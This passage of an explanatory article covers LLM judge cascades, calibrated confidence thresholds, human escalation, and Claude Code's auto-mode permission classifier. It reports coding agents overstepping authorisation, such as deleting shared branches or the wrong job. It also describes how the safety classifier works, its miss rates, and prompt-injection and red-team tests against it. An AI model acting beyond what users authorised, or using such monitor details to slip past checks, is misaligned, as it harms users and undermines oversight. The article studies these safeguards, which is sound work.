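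Their alternative is *simulated annotators*. The researchers show the judge five examples of one person's preferences and ask what that person would choose on the new item. They repeat this with examples from four other people and average the five sets of probabilities. If the five probabilities for response A are 90%, 85%, 80%, 70% and 60%, the judge chooses A with 77% confidence. If the simulated people disagree, the average is near 50%.

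This reduced the average gap to 9.5 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 7.5 for Mistral-7B. But most of the improvement on this dataset seems to come from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating particular people. When the researchers replaced the people's choices in GPT-4 Turbo's examples with random ones, the gap still fell from 22 points to 11.

The next step is to find the threshold using 500 *calibration items* that people have labelled. For any threshold, the developer counts the items on which the judge is at least that confident, and the number of those on which it disagrees with the human label. The observed disagreement could be low by luck, so the developer calculates an upper bound. If the judge disagrees on *k* of *n* items, the bound is the highest disagreement rate *R* that satisfies

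$$P\bigl(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k\bigr) \ge \delta$$

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing *k* or fewer disagreements among *n* items if the true rate is *R*. The researchers set δ, the accepted risk of error, to 10%. When *k* is zero, this is the calculation behind the rule of three, except that that rule uses 5%. The bound is exact for samples of any size, including small ones, where the usual normal approximation is unreliable.

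The developer then starts with a high threshold and lowers it step by step until the bound exceeds the permitted disagreement. Here is an invented example with a permitted disagreement of 10%:

| Confidence threshold | Items at or above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 90% | 250 | 17 | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| 85% | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 10.4% |

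The 85% threshold fails even though the observed disagreement is only 8%, so the developer uses 90%. In this example, the judge would decide about half of new items.

Testing many thresholds normally raises the risk that a bad one passes by luck. Testing them in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure avoids this. The search can end on a threshold that is too low only if the first one it tests with true disagreement above 10% passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

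The number of calibration items limits how fine the search for a threshold can be. If only 20 items reach a threshold, the upper bound on the error rate is 10.9% even with no errors, which is too high to meet the target. A stricter target would need more items.

To build a cascade, the developer repeats the procedure for each judge, starting with the cheapest. The developer sets each later judge's threshold using the calibration items that the earlier judges left unsettled. With three judges, each gets a third of the 10% risk, which keeps the risk for the whole cascade at 10%. If no judge is confident enough, the cascade gives no verdict.

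### What the threshold method achieved

Jung and colleagues built a cascade from Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo and tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. The target was 90% agreement with the majority of human raters. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random calibration items and counted how often agreement on the remaining items reached the target:

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
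|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, trusting any confidence of 90% or more | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold from the observed disagreement | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade, threshold from the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two rows show why the upper bound matters. Choosing a threshold by the observed disagreement missed the target in about half of the runs, as one would expect from a method that leaves no margin below the limit. The cascade with the bound had only 2 points less coverage and met the target at about the guaranteed rate.

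The two cheaper models gave 56% of the cascade's verdicts. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, the cascade covered 63.2% of the items, met the target in 91.0% of runs, and used GPT-4 for only 17.5% of the verdicts.

These models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a current cascade would cover. The procedure doesn't depend on the model, and a judge whose confidence is more accurate would cover more items at the same target.

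The savings are also smaller than they first appear. The researchers report that the cascade cut costs by up to 40%, but when it uses five simulated annotators, the baseline is GPT-4 also answering five times. On the chatbot conversations, the full cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once. With a single simulated annotator, the cascade cost 0.66 times as much, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

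The extra calls could still pay for themselves if people label the items the cascade leaves unlabeled. On 100,000 items, the additional 2.3 percentage points of coverage save 2,300 human labels, which cost at least $2,300 at Lambert's prices. The extra calls cost less than $2,200, at under a cent per GPT-4 verdict. Because human labels cost so much more than model verdicts, coverage usually matters more than which model labels an item.

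The items left over are also the ones people find hardest. When the researchers collected several human labels for each chatbot conversation, an average of 90% of raters chose the majority answer on items the cascade settled, and 82% on items it didn't. This is a good sign for the confidence measure, but it means a single human label is least dependable on the items that reach people.

### What the guarantee assumes

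The guarantee holds only if new items resemble the calibration items. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on responses from one group of chatbots and testing on responses from another. The cascade still met its 85% target in 91% of runs, although coverage fell to 55%. But the users' requests came from the same source in both cases. The violation is much more serious when a developer has trained a model against the judge, because training makes the judge's mistakes more common.

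The guarantee also covers only the average over all settled items. A judge could agree with people on 90% of them and still be wrong about nearly every item in a small category. The judges in Yue and Vance's experiments were wrong in this way about the capitals of former states. A judge can be confident in such mistakes, and those items then never go to a later reviewer.

A target for agreement is close to useless for rare harms, because a judge that calls everything safe with full confidence would easily pass the calibration test and settle every item. If 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, the 500 calibration items would probably include no harmful ones. A developer who needs to catch rare harms has to set a limit on the false-negative rate instead, and needs enough harmful calibration items to test whether the judge meets it.

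In their work on cascades of two models, Zeighami and colleagues prove that if a dataset contains few positive items, no method can guarantee finding a set share of them without raising many false alarms. With 100 harmful items among 100,000, a random sample contains too few of them to show where the threshold should be, so the only safe choice is to flag almost everything. Their method therefore offers a weaker guarantee for such cases, designed to hold on realistic data but not in the worst case.

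### A chain that ends with a person

*Trust or Escalate* leaves the remaining items without a verdict. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, add a person to the end of the chain. Their models answer multiple-choice questions instead of judging responses, but the problem of when to pass a question along the chain is the same.

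In the main experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answers first. A model is then asked whether the answer is correct, and the probability it gives to "yes", corrected using 100 questions with known answers, is the confidence estimate. If the estimate is too low, an 8-billion-parameter model answers the question instead. If the estimate itself is too uncertain at either stage, the question goes to a person.

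The researchers adjust the thresholds to minimise a total risk:

$$P(\text{wrong answer from a model}) + \lambda_c \times \text{cost} + \lambda_a \times P(\text{question goes to a person})$$

Here λ<sub>c</sub> and λ<sub>a</sub> convert computation and a person's time into an equivalent number of mistakes. The researchers set λ<sub>a</sub> to 0.1, so passing a question to a person is worthwhile only if the models have more than a 10% chance of getting it wrong. A developer could use a much lower value where mistakes are more serious. With λ<sub>a</sub> at 0.001, any chance of a mistake above 0.1% would justify asking a person.

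The cascade worked well on easy questions and hardly at all on difficult ones. The researchers compared its accuracy gain per unit of extra cost with the gain from switching from the small model to the large one. On two sets of school science questions, the cascade's gain per unit of cost was 118% and 38% higher. On two sets of medical exam questions, the differences were +6% and −4%, both within the margin of error. When the small model checked its own answers, instead of a different model checking them, there was no clear benefit on any of the four sets.

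A later version, *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* (2025), adds MMLU and again finds that the cascade beats a single model in most cases.

No people took part in the experiments with the workshop version's full chain. When a question reached the human stage, the system received the correct answer from the dataset. A real expert would sometimes be wrong and might disagree with another expert, so the results are a best case for the last stage.

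The system also learns only from questions that reach the human stage, because it receives the correct answer only for those. If the small model is confident and wrong, nobody finds out and the threshold doesn't change. A deferring judge therefore needs a random audit as much as a filter does. The developer could also send people a small random share of the confident answers and use their labels to adjust the thresholds.

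### A chain measured against a larger model

BARGAIN, a method from Zeighami and colleagues, uses a larger model's answers as the reference instead of people's. The developer sets a target, such as matching the larger model's answers 90% of the time, and an acceptable risk of missing it. The larger model labels a sample of about 500 records, as explained in hamel.dev's *Cut Classification Costs With a Model Cascade*, a summary of a talk by one of the researchers. The developer then picks the cheapest confidence threshold that meets the target on that sample. The small model's answer is used if its confidence is above the threshold, and the larger model answers the rest.

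BARGAIN's method is close to that of Jung and colleagues, but it chooses which records to label more carefully. It starts with the records on which the small model is most confident, labels just enough of them to tell whether a confidence threshold meets the target, and then moves to the next lower threshold. It stops when a threshold seems to fail, so it uses few labels on records that the small model would not end up deciding. An earlier method, SUPG, chose which records to label without regard to the target and relied on an approximation that holds only for large samples. In some tests, SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time, although it was allowed to miss only 10% of the time. Across eight datasets, BARGAIN reduced the use of the large model by up to 86% more than SUPG did.

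The large model's answers are cheap compared with human labels, so this kind of cascade is much easier to set up and to recalibrate when the data change. But it guarantees a level of agreement only with the large model, not with people. Suppose the large model agrees with people on 85% of yes-or-no items, and the cascade matches the large model on 90%. If the two kinds of mismatch are independent, the cascade agrees with people on 78% of the items. If they aren't, the figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how they overlap.

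The cascade also inherits any bias in the large model, because the small model counts as correct whenever it makes the same mistake. A developer who uses BARGAIN to save money should still check the finished cascade against a few hundred human labels.

### Filtering training data

Small models also screen training data, where the amount of text can make larger models too expensive. This filter has only one stage, so nobody reviews what it discards, and everything it keeps goes into training.

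A small model that filters for general quality can make many mistakes and still be useful. Suppose 50,000 of a million documents are poor, and the model removes 80% of them along with 5% of the good ones. It discards 40,000 poor documents and 47,500 good ones, so more than half of the documents it discards are good. The share of poor documents in the training set still falls from 5% to about 1%.

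Losing good documents does more harm if they have something in common. A filter that discards text to which a small model assigns a low probability, as Xiao and Zhu describe, may remove much dialect, poetry or specialist writing because the small model was trained on little of it. A developer can check for this by reading random samples of both the discarded and the kept documents. Training two small models, one on the filtered data and one on a random selection of the same size, tests more directly whether the filter helps. Filters don't always help, and Lee, Lee and Chang found that discarding weak examples made their student model worse.

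The questions a small model answers about each document should also be simple. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (Negi, Waskow and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models of about 4 to 32 billion parameters could mark the opinions in product and restaurant reviews. The models were reliable at finding individual phrases, such as "battery life" or "hoped for better", but much less reliable at recording how the phrases belonged together. A filter that checks whether a document mentions a dangerous chemical is therefore more likely to work than one that checks whether the document explains how to make it, although the first will also discard many harmless documents about chemistry.

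## A deployed case: a classifier instead of approval prompts

Anthropic uses a two-stage filter to approve its coding agent's actions. An action that the filter wrongly approves can delete files or publish secrets. In March 2026 Anthropic released a preview of *auto mode* to some customers. In this mode, a classifier replaces Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) dates the general release to 10 July, and on 14 August auto mode became the default on several paid plans. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor, start in auto mode on every plan, except at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

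The prompts had not worked well as a safeguard. According to Anthropic, users were approving 93% of them when auto mode came out. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's terminal users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. For many users, the classifier was therefore replacing very little human review.

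### The order of checks

Each action that the agent proposes goes through a series of checks, and the first one that applies settles it:

1. **Fixed rules.** Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. Users can write rules that allow or forbid particular commands, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. **Edits to the project.** Changes to files in the project folder normally go ahead too, because the user can review them afterwards in the project's version history.
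3. **A fast filter.** Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It answers yes or no to blocking the action, in a single token, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. **Slower reasoning.** If the filter flags an action, the classifier looks at it again and reasons before deciding. Actions that the filter passes never reach this stage.
5. **A person.** After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

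Both stages use the same model. At launch this was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which is especially small. The first stage takes little compute because it writes one token instead of a chain of reasoning. The second stage saves compute because it can reuse nearly all of the processing of the input.

When an action is blocked, the session continues. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. If the check fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

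A separate detector scans the web pages, files and other material that the agent reads. It looks for *prompt injection*, which means instructions planted there to take control of the agent, and adds a warning if it finds any.

### Deciding what the user has authorised

The classifier has to recognise dangerous actions and decide whether the user has authorised them. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the code, and it moved to delete branches from the shared copy. In another, a user asked the agent to cancel a job, and it tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the agent is working towards the user's goal but does more than the user allowed. The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent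 chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

In the March design, the classifier saw only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they couldn't sway the classifier toward approval. It also removed the results of earlier actions, which might contain planted instructions. The drawback is that if the agent tried to delete a job the user never named, the classifier couldn't tell whether the agent had found the name in a search or made it up.

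Anthropic tried other versions of the classifier. Including the explanations and results made it less accurate on overeager actions. The version shown only the actions had the fewest misses, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. This is a systematic bias, so repeated checks would probably not remove it. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. According to the current documentation, users who want to lift a block have to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, such as which branch the agent may overwrite.

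### The March measurements

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions, first with the fast filter alone and then with both stages:

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False-negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | False-negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

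The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through about one in nine of the overeager actions the filter had caught. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, then for every 100,000 actions, adding this stage would prevent about 8,100 false alarms and let through about 10 more dangerous actions.

Auto mode would hardly be usable without the second stage. The first stage alone has a false-positive rate of 8.5%, so a session would reach its limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and the approval prompts would return. With both stages the rate is 0.4%, and a session would reach the limit after about 5,000 harmless actions.

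Anthropic's estimate of how often auto mode misses dangerous actions, 17%, is much less certain than its estimate of the false-positive rate, 0.4%. The 17% corresponds to 9 misses among 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for the false-positive rate is only about 0.3% to 0.5%.

The miss rate is also uncertain because Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic used the same set to tune the first stage and to compare versions of the classifier's input, so the miss rate on new actions of the same kind could well be higher.

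*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions (95% confidence interval 74–87%). Anthropic's figure was 17%, and the paper attributes the difference to the different workload. Neither figure is a good estimate for a user whose requests are vaguer than those of Anthropic's employees but clearer than those in the stress test.

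### Paid testers against the classifier

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human reviewers. A research company recruited 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The classifier then judged the same commands.

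The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic reports the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester approved | Tester blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 110 | 6 | 116 |
| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If these testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

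The classifier's rate stayed level through a session, while the testers' fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 prompts. This is the approval fatigue that Anthropic gave as a reason for building auto mode. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the testers' low overall rate, because those who had seen few prompts still approved five in six dangerous commands. Some of the decline may also have occurred because testers who clicked through quickly would have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

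Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. People protecting their own files would probably check more carefully, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the classifier. So the classifier may be better than a typical user even if the trial greatly underestimates how well people catch these commands.

The reliability of the 89% is harder to judge. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of different commands, and if there were only a few dozen, the figure is much less precise than it looks. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the right decision in the March cases often depended on what the user had authorised. The higher catch rate in August (89%, against 83% in March) therefore doesn't show that the classifier had improved.

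The trial also measured only false negatives, so a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. Anthropic reported no false-positive rate for the testers or the classifier in this trial. The 0.4% rate it gives for the classifier comes from an earlier version with fewer rules.

### Real sessions and commissioned attacks

Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026, from users who had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged all these sessions for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A 7 meant harm comparable to deleting records from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

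These are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of which involved serious harm. If the systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes.

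Users at that time also chose auto mode, and they may have been more experienced or done different work. Anthropic doesn't report checking the model's grades against human ones. But the comparison could also understate the benefit of auto mode, if auto mode sessions ran longer and gave the agent more chances to do harm. The comparison is weak evidence either way. The trial with paid testers is more informative because both reviewers judged the same commands.

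Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial cases designed to expose its weaknesses. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of that improvement was on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, which suggests Anthropic had fixed more than the cases it knew about. Anthropic warns that the 7% rate doesn't describe ordinary use.

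Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the attempts succeeded. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because the agents resisted almost all of these attacks without it. With the permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded (about 2 in 2,160). By the rule of three, 72 independent scenarios without a success are also compatible with a true success rate as high as about 4%.

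### Prompts, plans and production systems

By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts and rejecting 3%. A careful user would do the same if only 3% of the actions were bad, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval before starting work, so they were evidently willing to refuse.

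The two rates measure different things. Users often reject a plan to edit it, since they can respond by telling the agent what to change, and probably few of those rejections concern danger. Still, users have to read a plan to object to it, and they are well placed to judge whether the agent has understood what they want. A permission prompt shows a single command in the middle of the work, perhaps the fiftieth that day, and the command's effects may not be obvious even to a programmer.

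Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). In March it said that replacing careful manual approval with the classifier was arguably a step backwards. This seems to conflict with the 13.6% figure, but the trial measured people clicking through routine prompts, so it can't show how well an engineer checks one important change to a system they know. The advice is sensible, but Anthropic hasn't published a measurement of careful review to support it.

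Some users already divide the work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that Anthropic selected as examples. A cloud engineer at Gusto, a business software company, leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Before auto mode came out, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had built a similar system in which a small model approved about 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

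Vorwerck also reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier was useful. But the blocks could equally have been false alarms. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. Someone would have to read a sample of the blocked actions to estimate how many were dangerous.

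### Meta's product risk reviews

Meta has automated a different kind of approval, the internal review of new features for risks to privacy and safety. Human reviewers previously had to approve changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before release. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews, based on internal documents obtained by the US broadcaster NPR. A product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an immediate decision that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements.

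Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. But the documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier, whereas Meta's system, as the documents described it, relied on answers from the product team that wanted approval. That team also decided whether to ask for a human review. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch, so a team has a reason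 to describe its project as routine.

Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025, reportedly more than 100 (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reports that Michel Protti, the executive in charge of the reviews, explained the cuts by saying that technology could now handle routine processes.

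Meta's own account, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, March 2026), says the company does tens of thousands of these reviews a year. In most cases AI now does the first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. The system also scans product proposals and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code, so it may depend less on what a team chooses to report. Meta's stated goal is to make manual review "the fallback — not the default".

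Protti says the results are better but gives no error rates and doesn't say what share of the automated decisions the experts check. Meta told Allyn and Bond in 2025 that it audits the decisions no person reviews, but without the audit results, nobody outside the company can tell whether the system misses more risks than the reviewers did.

Such a comparison would be harder to make than Anthropic's, because a privacy problem may take months to appear and experts can disagree about whether a feature is acceptable. Meta could still have experts review a random sample of products without seeing the automated decisions, and publish how often the experts' decisions differed from the automated ones.

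Meta has released similar figures for content moderation, where it is also replacing people with language models. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta says that in tests since March 2026 its models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. An insider disputes this account, saying the models still remove harmless posts and the change is happening too quickly for the amount of oversight.

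## Which decisions should stay with people

Anthropic advises its users to check high-stakes production changes themselves, and Meta says its experts concentrate on new and high-impact reviews. A developer choosing which decisions to leave to people can start by comparing the time and money a human decision takes with the losses it prevents.

### A cost rule

Having a person decide a case instead of the proxy pays when

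$$(e_{\text{proxy}} - e_{\text{person}}) \times C > r$$

Here *e*<sub>proxy</sub> and *e*<sub>person</sub> are the error rates of the proxy and the person on cases of that kind, *C* is the cost of an error and *r* is the cost of a review. If a review costs $5, an error costs $200 and people get 1% of cases wrong, review saves money when the proxy's error rate is above 3.5%. At exactly 3.5%, reviewing 100 cases costs $500 and prevents 2.5 errors, which would also have cost $500.

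| Cost of an error | Proxy error rate above which a $5 review pays |
|---|---|
| $20 | 26% |
| $200 | 3.5% |
| $2,000 | 1.25% |
| $200,000 | Just over 1% |

As errors become more serious, the proxy error rate above which a person should take over falls toward the human error rate of 1%, but never below it. If the proxy makes fewer mistakes than the person, replacing it with the person does harm, and the harm grows with the seriousness of the errors. High stakes are therefore a poor argument for human review unless the reviewer is good at the task.

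The developer should apply the rule to each kind of case separately. Suppose a proxy is wrong on 1% of routine cases and 20% of unusual ones, and one case in 20 is unusual. Its overall error rate is about 2%. At $200 per error, that rate suggests reviewing no cases, but the unusual ones are well worth reviewing.

### Where the rule breaks down

In a new situation, there are no labelled cases from which to estimate the error rates, so developers often use the model's confidence instead, with mixed results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that, in fact-checking, using the model's confidence to combine its ratings with people's worked better than relying on either alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gain from this approach on a wider range of questions, including science, long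 documents and spotting deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, the majority vote of human raters 49.9%, and the combination 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The model's confidence didn't help identify those questions, because it was about as high when the model was wrong as when it was right.

The rule also counts one loss of $200,000 the same as a thousand losses of $200. A company can absorb the small losses, notice the pattern and fix the proxy. But a single large loss, such as the deletion of every customer record, could put the company out of business before it can fix anything. Even with a low error rate, a disaster can become likely if the proxy takes many actions. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 actions is 63%.

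The developer deciding whether to use human review may not bear the full loss from an error. If a $200 error costs the developer only $20 and users the rest, a developer counting only its own costs will skip review unless the proxy is wrong more than 26% of the time. Counting the full loss brings the threshold back to 3.5%, but the developer has little financial reason to do so unless a law, a contract or its reputation makes it pay.

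### Decisions to keep, and the objections

Irreversible and severe actions are the obvious candidates for human approval. The best objection is that people may be worse than the proxy at recognising them, as the 1,053 paid testers were when they let most of the dangerous commands through. But people can do much better when judging safety is the whole task. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related items. Without AI help, groups of three identified 89.7% of the unsafe plans in a set of detailed plans for AI agents. Their task was too different from the testers' for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that the conditions of review matter a great deal.

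A developer can also make many of these actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for a month or delaying a payment by a day. This often takes less work than review and leaves fewer actions for people to approve.

Decisions about contested values may also need to stay with people, because there may be no correct answer for a model to match. People disagree about whether a joke about a religion is hateful, and more data won't settle it. It makes sense for people to write the policy for such cases, because those affected by it can argue about it and hold someone responsible for it. A model can then apply the policy to most cases, since a single reviewer's opinion is no more authoritative than the model's, and the model may predict the majority view better.

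A model that helps people express their views can also change those views. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave crowdworkers a model's suggested labels on subjective tasks. The workers were no faster, but they felt more confident and adopted many of the suggestions, which significantly changed the overall mix of labels. The model seemed more accurate when judged against these labels.

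It also seems sensible to send people cases unlike those on which the developer tested the proxy, but people may do worse on these cases than the proxy does. Xu and colleagues found that, on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, the model got 37.7% right and people without help got 28.4%. The raters came from an online recruitment service, so experts would probably have done better on the technical questions. An unfamiliar case should go to someone who knows the subject, and if nobody does, it may be better to postpone or refuse the action.

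The developer also needs a way to recognise unfamiliar cases. Simple signs, such as a new language, tool or kind of customer, can be more useful than the model's confidence.

Human judgement is also valuable when the model judging an output may share a fault with the model that produced it. The cheapest alternative to a person is a second judge model from another company. Shi and colleagues compared people with Claude Sonnet and Gemini models and found that the two models' mistakes overlapped more with each other (a correlation of 0.60) than with people's (0.41). If the right answer were always picked whenever either judge had it, the two models together would have reached 74.9% accuracy, and either model paired with people would have reached 78–79%. People therefore add something that a second model doesn't, though these accuracies are upper limits because nobody can pick the right answer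 every time in practice.

A second model is worth trying because it costs little, but it will miss some errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined reviews of different models found only 56.7% of the errors planted in code and analysis. An automated matcher decided whether a review had found an error, so the true share may differ somewhat. The figure also doesn't show that people would have found the rest.

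The case for leaving decisions to people is strongest for the choice of rubric, threshold and acceptable error rate. A model can draft a rubric, and software can find the threshold that gives 90% agreement with people. But someone has to decide whether 90% is enough, and that depends on who would be harmed by the other 10%. A model also can't reliably check its own rubric, because if it has misunderstood the task, it will approve a rubric with the same misunderstanding. These choices come up rarely, so a developer can have several people work on them for days.

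### Do people improve the final decision?

People often make the final decision after seeing a model's recommendation, on the assumption that the two together will do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It used Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, to compare different kinds of tasks.

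People with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison varied a great deal by type of task:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
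| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |

One team tested the same setup on different tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and people with the AI's help were 69% accurate. On photographs of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

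Their update (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers generative AI and almost entirely different studies. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). Results were better where people and AI did different parts of the work, though this could reflect other differences between the experiments. AI agents replaced human reviewers in finding the studies and extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which is a rather small audit.

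Both analyses probably make combinations of a person and a model look slightly worse than they are. They compare the combination with the higher of the two separate scores, which luck in that experiment tends to raise, so the standard is slightly too high. Developers also don't always know beforehand whether the person or the model will do better.

Still, the pattern counts against final human approval. Approving or blocking an action is a choice among fixed options, and a developer usually automates that choice only when the model is already good. Adding a person gave the worst results under those conditions.

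### Automation bias

One likely reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to trust automated recommendations and check them too little. In its summary of the research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Errors of omission matter in a cascade because a reviewer may assume that anything the filter passed is safe.

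Expertise reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, so the study didn't measure how radiologists work with a real product.

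Shi and colleagues found a similar problem when people judged AI behaviour. In one version of their test, raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with reasons. In another, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The figures in the third column follow from the published results:

| How people judged | Model errors they got right | Correct model answers they got wrong | Overall accuracy |
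|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | About 24% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's possible answers | 20.6% | About 16% | 61.7% |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | About 22% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's help on parts | 21.8% | About 11% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. The share of unsafe plans they recognised also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's. These comparisons are observational, so the help may not explain the whole drop. The assisting models also couldn't search the web, unlike the versions that set the standard on two of the eight datasets.

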